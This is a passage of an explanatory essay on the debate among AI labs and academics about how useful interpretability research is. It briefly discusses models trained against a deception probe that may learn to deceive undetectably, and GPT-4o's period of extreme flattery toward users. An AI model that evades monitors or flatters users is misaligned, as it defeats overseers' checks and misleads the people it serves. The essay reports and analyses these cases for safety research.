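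Another reader gave a stronger reason to continue. Many pragmatic methods produce a signal of bad behaviour that a developer can use to improve the model. If a probe flags half of a model's deceptive answers and the developer trains the model until the probe flags none, the model may have stopped deceiving, or it may have learned to deceive in ways the probe can't detect. Using the probe to choose between finished models is safer than training against it, but still favours models that evade it. A developer who understood the cause of the deception could fix it directly, and the explanation might be harder for a model to evade.

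The same reader thought ambitious work could succeed with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. Using AI for that labour looks more realistic now than in December 2025, because AI agents wrote the descriptions in Goodfire's 2026 study of neurons.

### Whether anyone can plan a breakthrough

In a comment on DeepMind's post, the independent researcher Richard Ngo objected to how its authors choose projects. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. He feared that safety researchers were no longer even trying to solve alignment.

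Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind answered that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements, and that many safety researchers believe such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Ngo then withdrew some of his wording and separated three kinds of work. Science means looking for principles that would let people know in advance that a method works, engineering means improving models without such principles, and the third kind mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. He worried that pragmatic interpretability, though intended as engineering, could drift towards persuasion. Research on evaluation awareness, for instance, might help fix a model or might only produce a worrying result for a report.

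Nanda and colleagues had partly conceded the point about breakthroughs. They think undirected research may well produce the most important insights, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. But they believe researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. Neither side can support its view with data, because nobody has counted how many useful findings in interpretability began with a practical goal and how many with curiosity. The best-known cases support both sides.

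David Bau of Northeastern University took a position close to Ngo's. When the organisers of the NeurIPS mechanistic interpretability workshop asked for his opinion of DeepMind's post, he replied with *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), which draws on the history of Venetian glassmaking. He defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thanked Nanda for changing course openly but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability out of his 2021 list of research priorities, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, because he was sceptical of it. He blamed the field's long attachment to the approach partly on a culture of "genius worship" around Olah.

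Hendrycks correctly predicted that complete reverse-engineering would not arrive soon. He had a stake in the argument, because he had co-written *Representation Engineering*, which offered a rival approach. The ambitious programme still produced useful tools, as the DeepMind team agrees. Anthropic used one of them, circuit tracing, to check its account of how Claude Opus 4.6 handled a rigged calculator.

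### What university researchers ask of the field

Four months before DeepMind's announcement, Potts had reached a similar conclusion about safety, where he could not name a success for interpretability. But he drew a different lesson and strongly supports the research. He argues that biologists are not discouraged by the difficulty of understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

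Potts's example was GPT-4o, which for a time in 2025 was extremely flattering to its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour. Its developers found the causes by informal analysis and fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a conversation). As far as the public knew, nobody had found a circuit responsible, and no analysis of the model's internals had given a warning. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would pay mainly for people and AI systems to attack it, but he would also invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

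He saw more success in improving models. Researchers who studied induction heads went on to design better alternatives to the transformer, and others improved image models after finding that the models used some tokens as scratch space. He therefore advised the field to develop deeper theory, study phenomena people care about, demonstrably improve models, and diversify away from AI safety.

In 2026 Orgad and colleagues asked why so little interpretability research gets used. Most of them work at universities, and two of them, Saphra and Wiegreffe, had written the history of the word "mechanistic". They call research actionable if it changes a decision made for a purpose outside interpretability.

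Orgad and colleagues partly blame academic incentives. Reviewers may accept a paper for a new method without asking whether anyone could use it, and may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Researchers developing ordinary machine-learning methods have to show gains on established benchmarks, but interpretability has no equivalent that everyone accepts. Interpretability researchers often compare their methods only with other interpretability methods, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve".

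Their most specific figure comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable. This is hard to interpret. People who submitted to that workshop presumably thought their work was useful, so the share in the whole field could be higher. But a submission counted even if only one reviewer objected. If every paper had three independent reviewers, each would have to object to only 8% of papers to produce a figure of about 22%.

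Orgad and colleagues rate research by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it tests that action. Redwood's circuit in GPT-2 rates low on both because it specifies no action, though they value it as groundwork. Methods for editing facts, such as ROME, rate high on both. Orgad and colleagues also argue that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects how the model really works. But Hase and colleagues had found that success was poor evidence of this for ROME, so whether a method is useful and whether its explanation is correct need separate tests.

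### Which later results answer Potts

Researchers would answer Potts if they examined the internals of a model that people use and this alerted them to a safety problem or helped them fix one. Anthropic came close within two months of his paper with its audit of Sonnet 4.5, which revealed a problem with the tests but not how to fix it.

The closest parallel to the GPT-4o case is probably Claude Opus 4.6's tendency to answer English prompts in other languages, though this was less serious than extreme flattery. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the model's activations to help trace the problem to faulty training examples.

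The probes in Gemini are a concrete gain for safety, but they are used to detect bad intentions in the model's users, not the faults in the model's own behaviour that Potts was asking about.

Potts could now name several successes, but none is the complete example he wanted, in which an internal signal reveals a serious fault that behavioural tests missed and the explanation leads to a repair. Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 involved a serious enough fault, but most of the answer came from the written transcripts.

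### What the groups share and what still divides them

Universities and companies now broadly agree on how to check a result. DeepMind advises trying prompts and probes first, and Orgad and colleagues similarly demand that interpretability methods beat prompting and fine-tuning. All the groups test explanations by intervening on the model. They are also in close contact. Lindsey, Bau and Casper commented on drafts of DeepMind's post, and Nanda and Lindsey commented on Gao's reply to it.

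The DeepMind team and Gao disagree about what counts as progress. The team wants to judge even ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, while Gao counts a smaller circuit that passes a stricter test as progress, even if nobody has a use for it yet.

Researchers' purposes also differ. DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams justify their work by its contribution to safety. Potts values what interpretability can teach linguists and cognitive scientists, which is what first interested many university researchers. Orgad and colleagues want it to serve doctors and regulators too. They also mention a project that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system, and taught them to grandmasters.

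Goodfire combines an ambitious aim with a commercial one. In *on optimism for interpretability*, the company says it believes it can engineer frontier systems that people understand. Its *intentional design* proposes using interpretability to steer training as it happens, since developers now correct a model's course only occasionally and with poor information. Potts would count this as improving models, but it is a reason for concern for people who worry that interpretability speeds up capabilities.

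Theory has more support among academics and ambitious researchers than among the pragmatic groups. Potts wants much more of it, and Gao has hopes for singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study why networks generalise as they do. Nanda and colleagues would welcome any theory leading to a method that works on an important task, but they are sceptical of basic science without clear milestones.

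The groups differ most in how long they are willing to wait for results. DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and particularly values results within two to five. Anthropic's team now emphasises the next 6 to 18 months. Bau's argument includes no deadline, and a doctoral student who begins a project in December 2026 will probably still be working on it after Anthropic's 18 months have passed.
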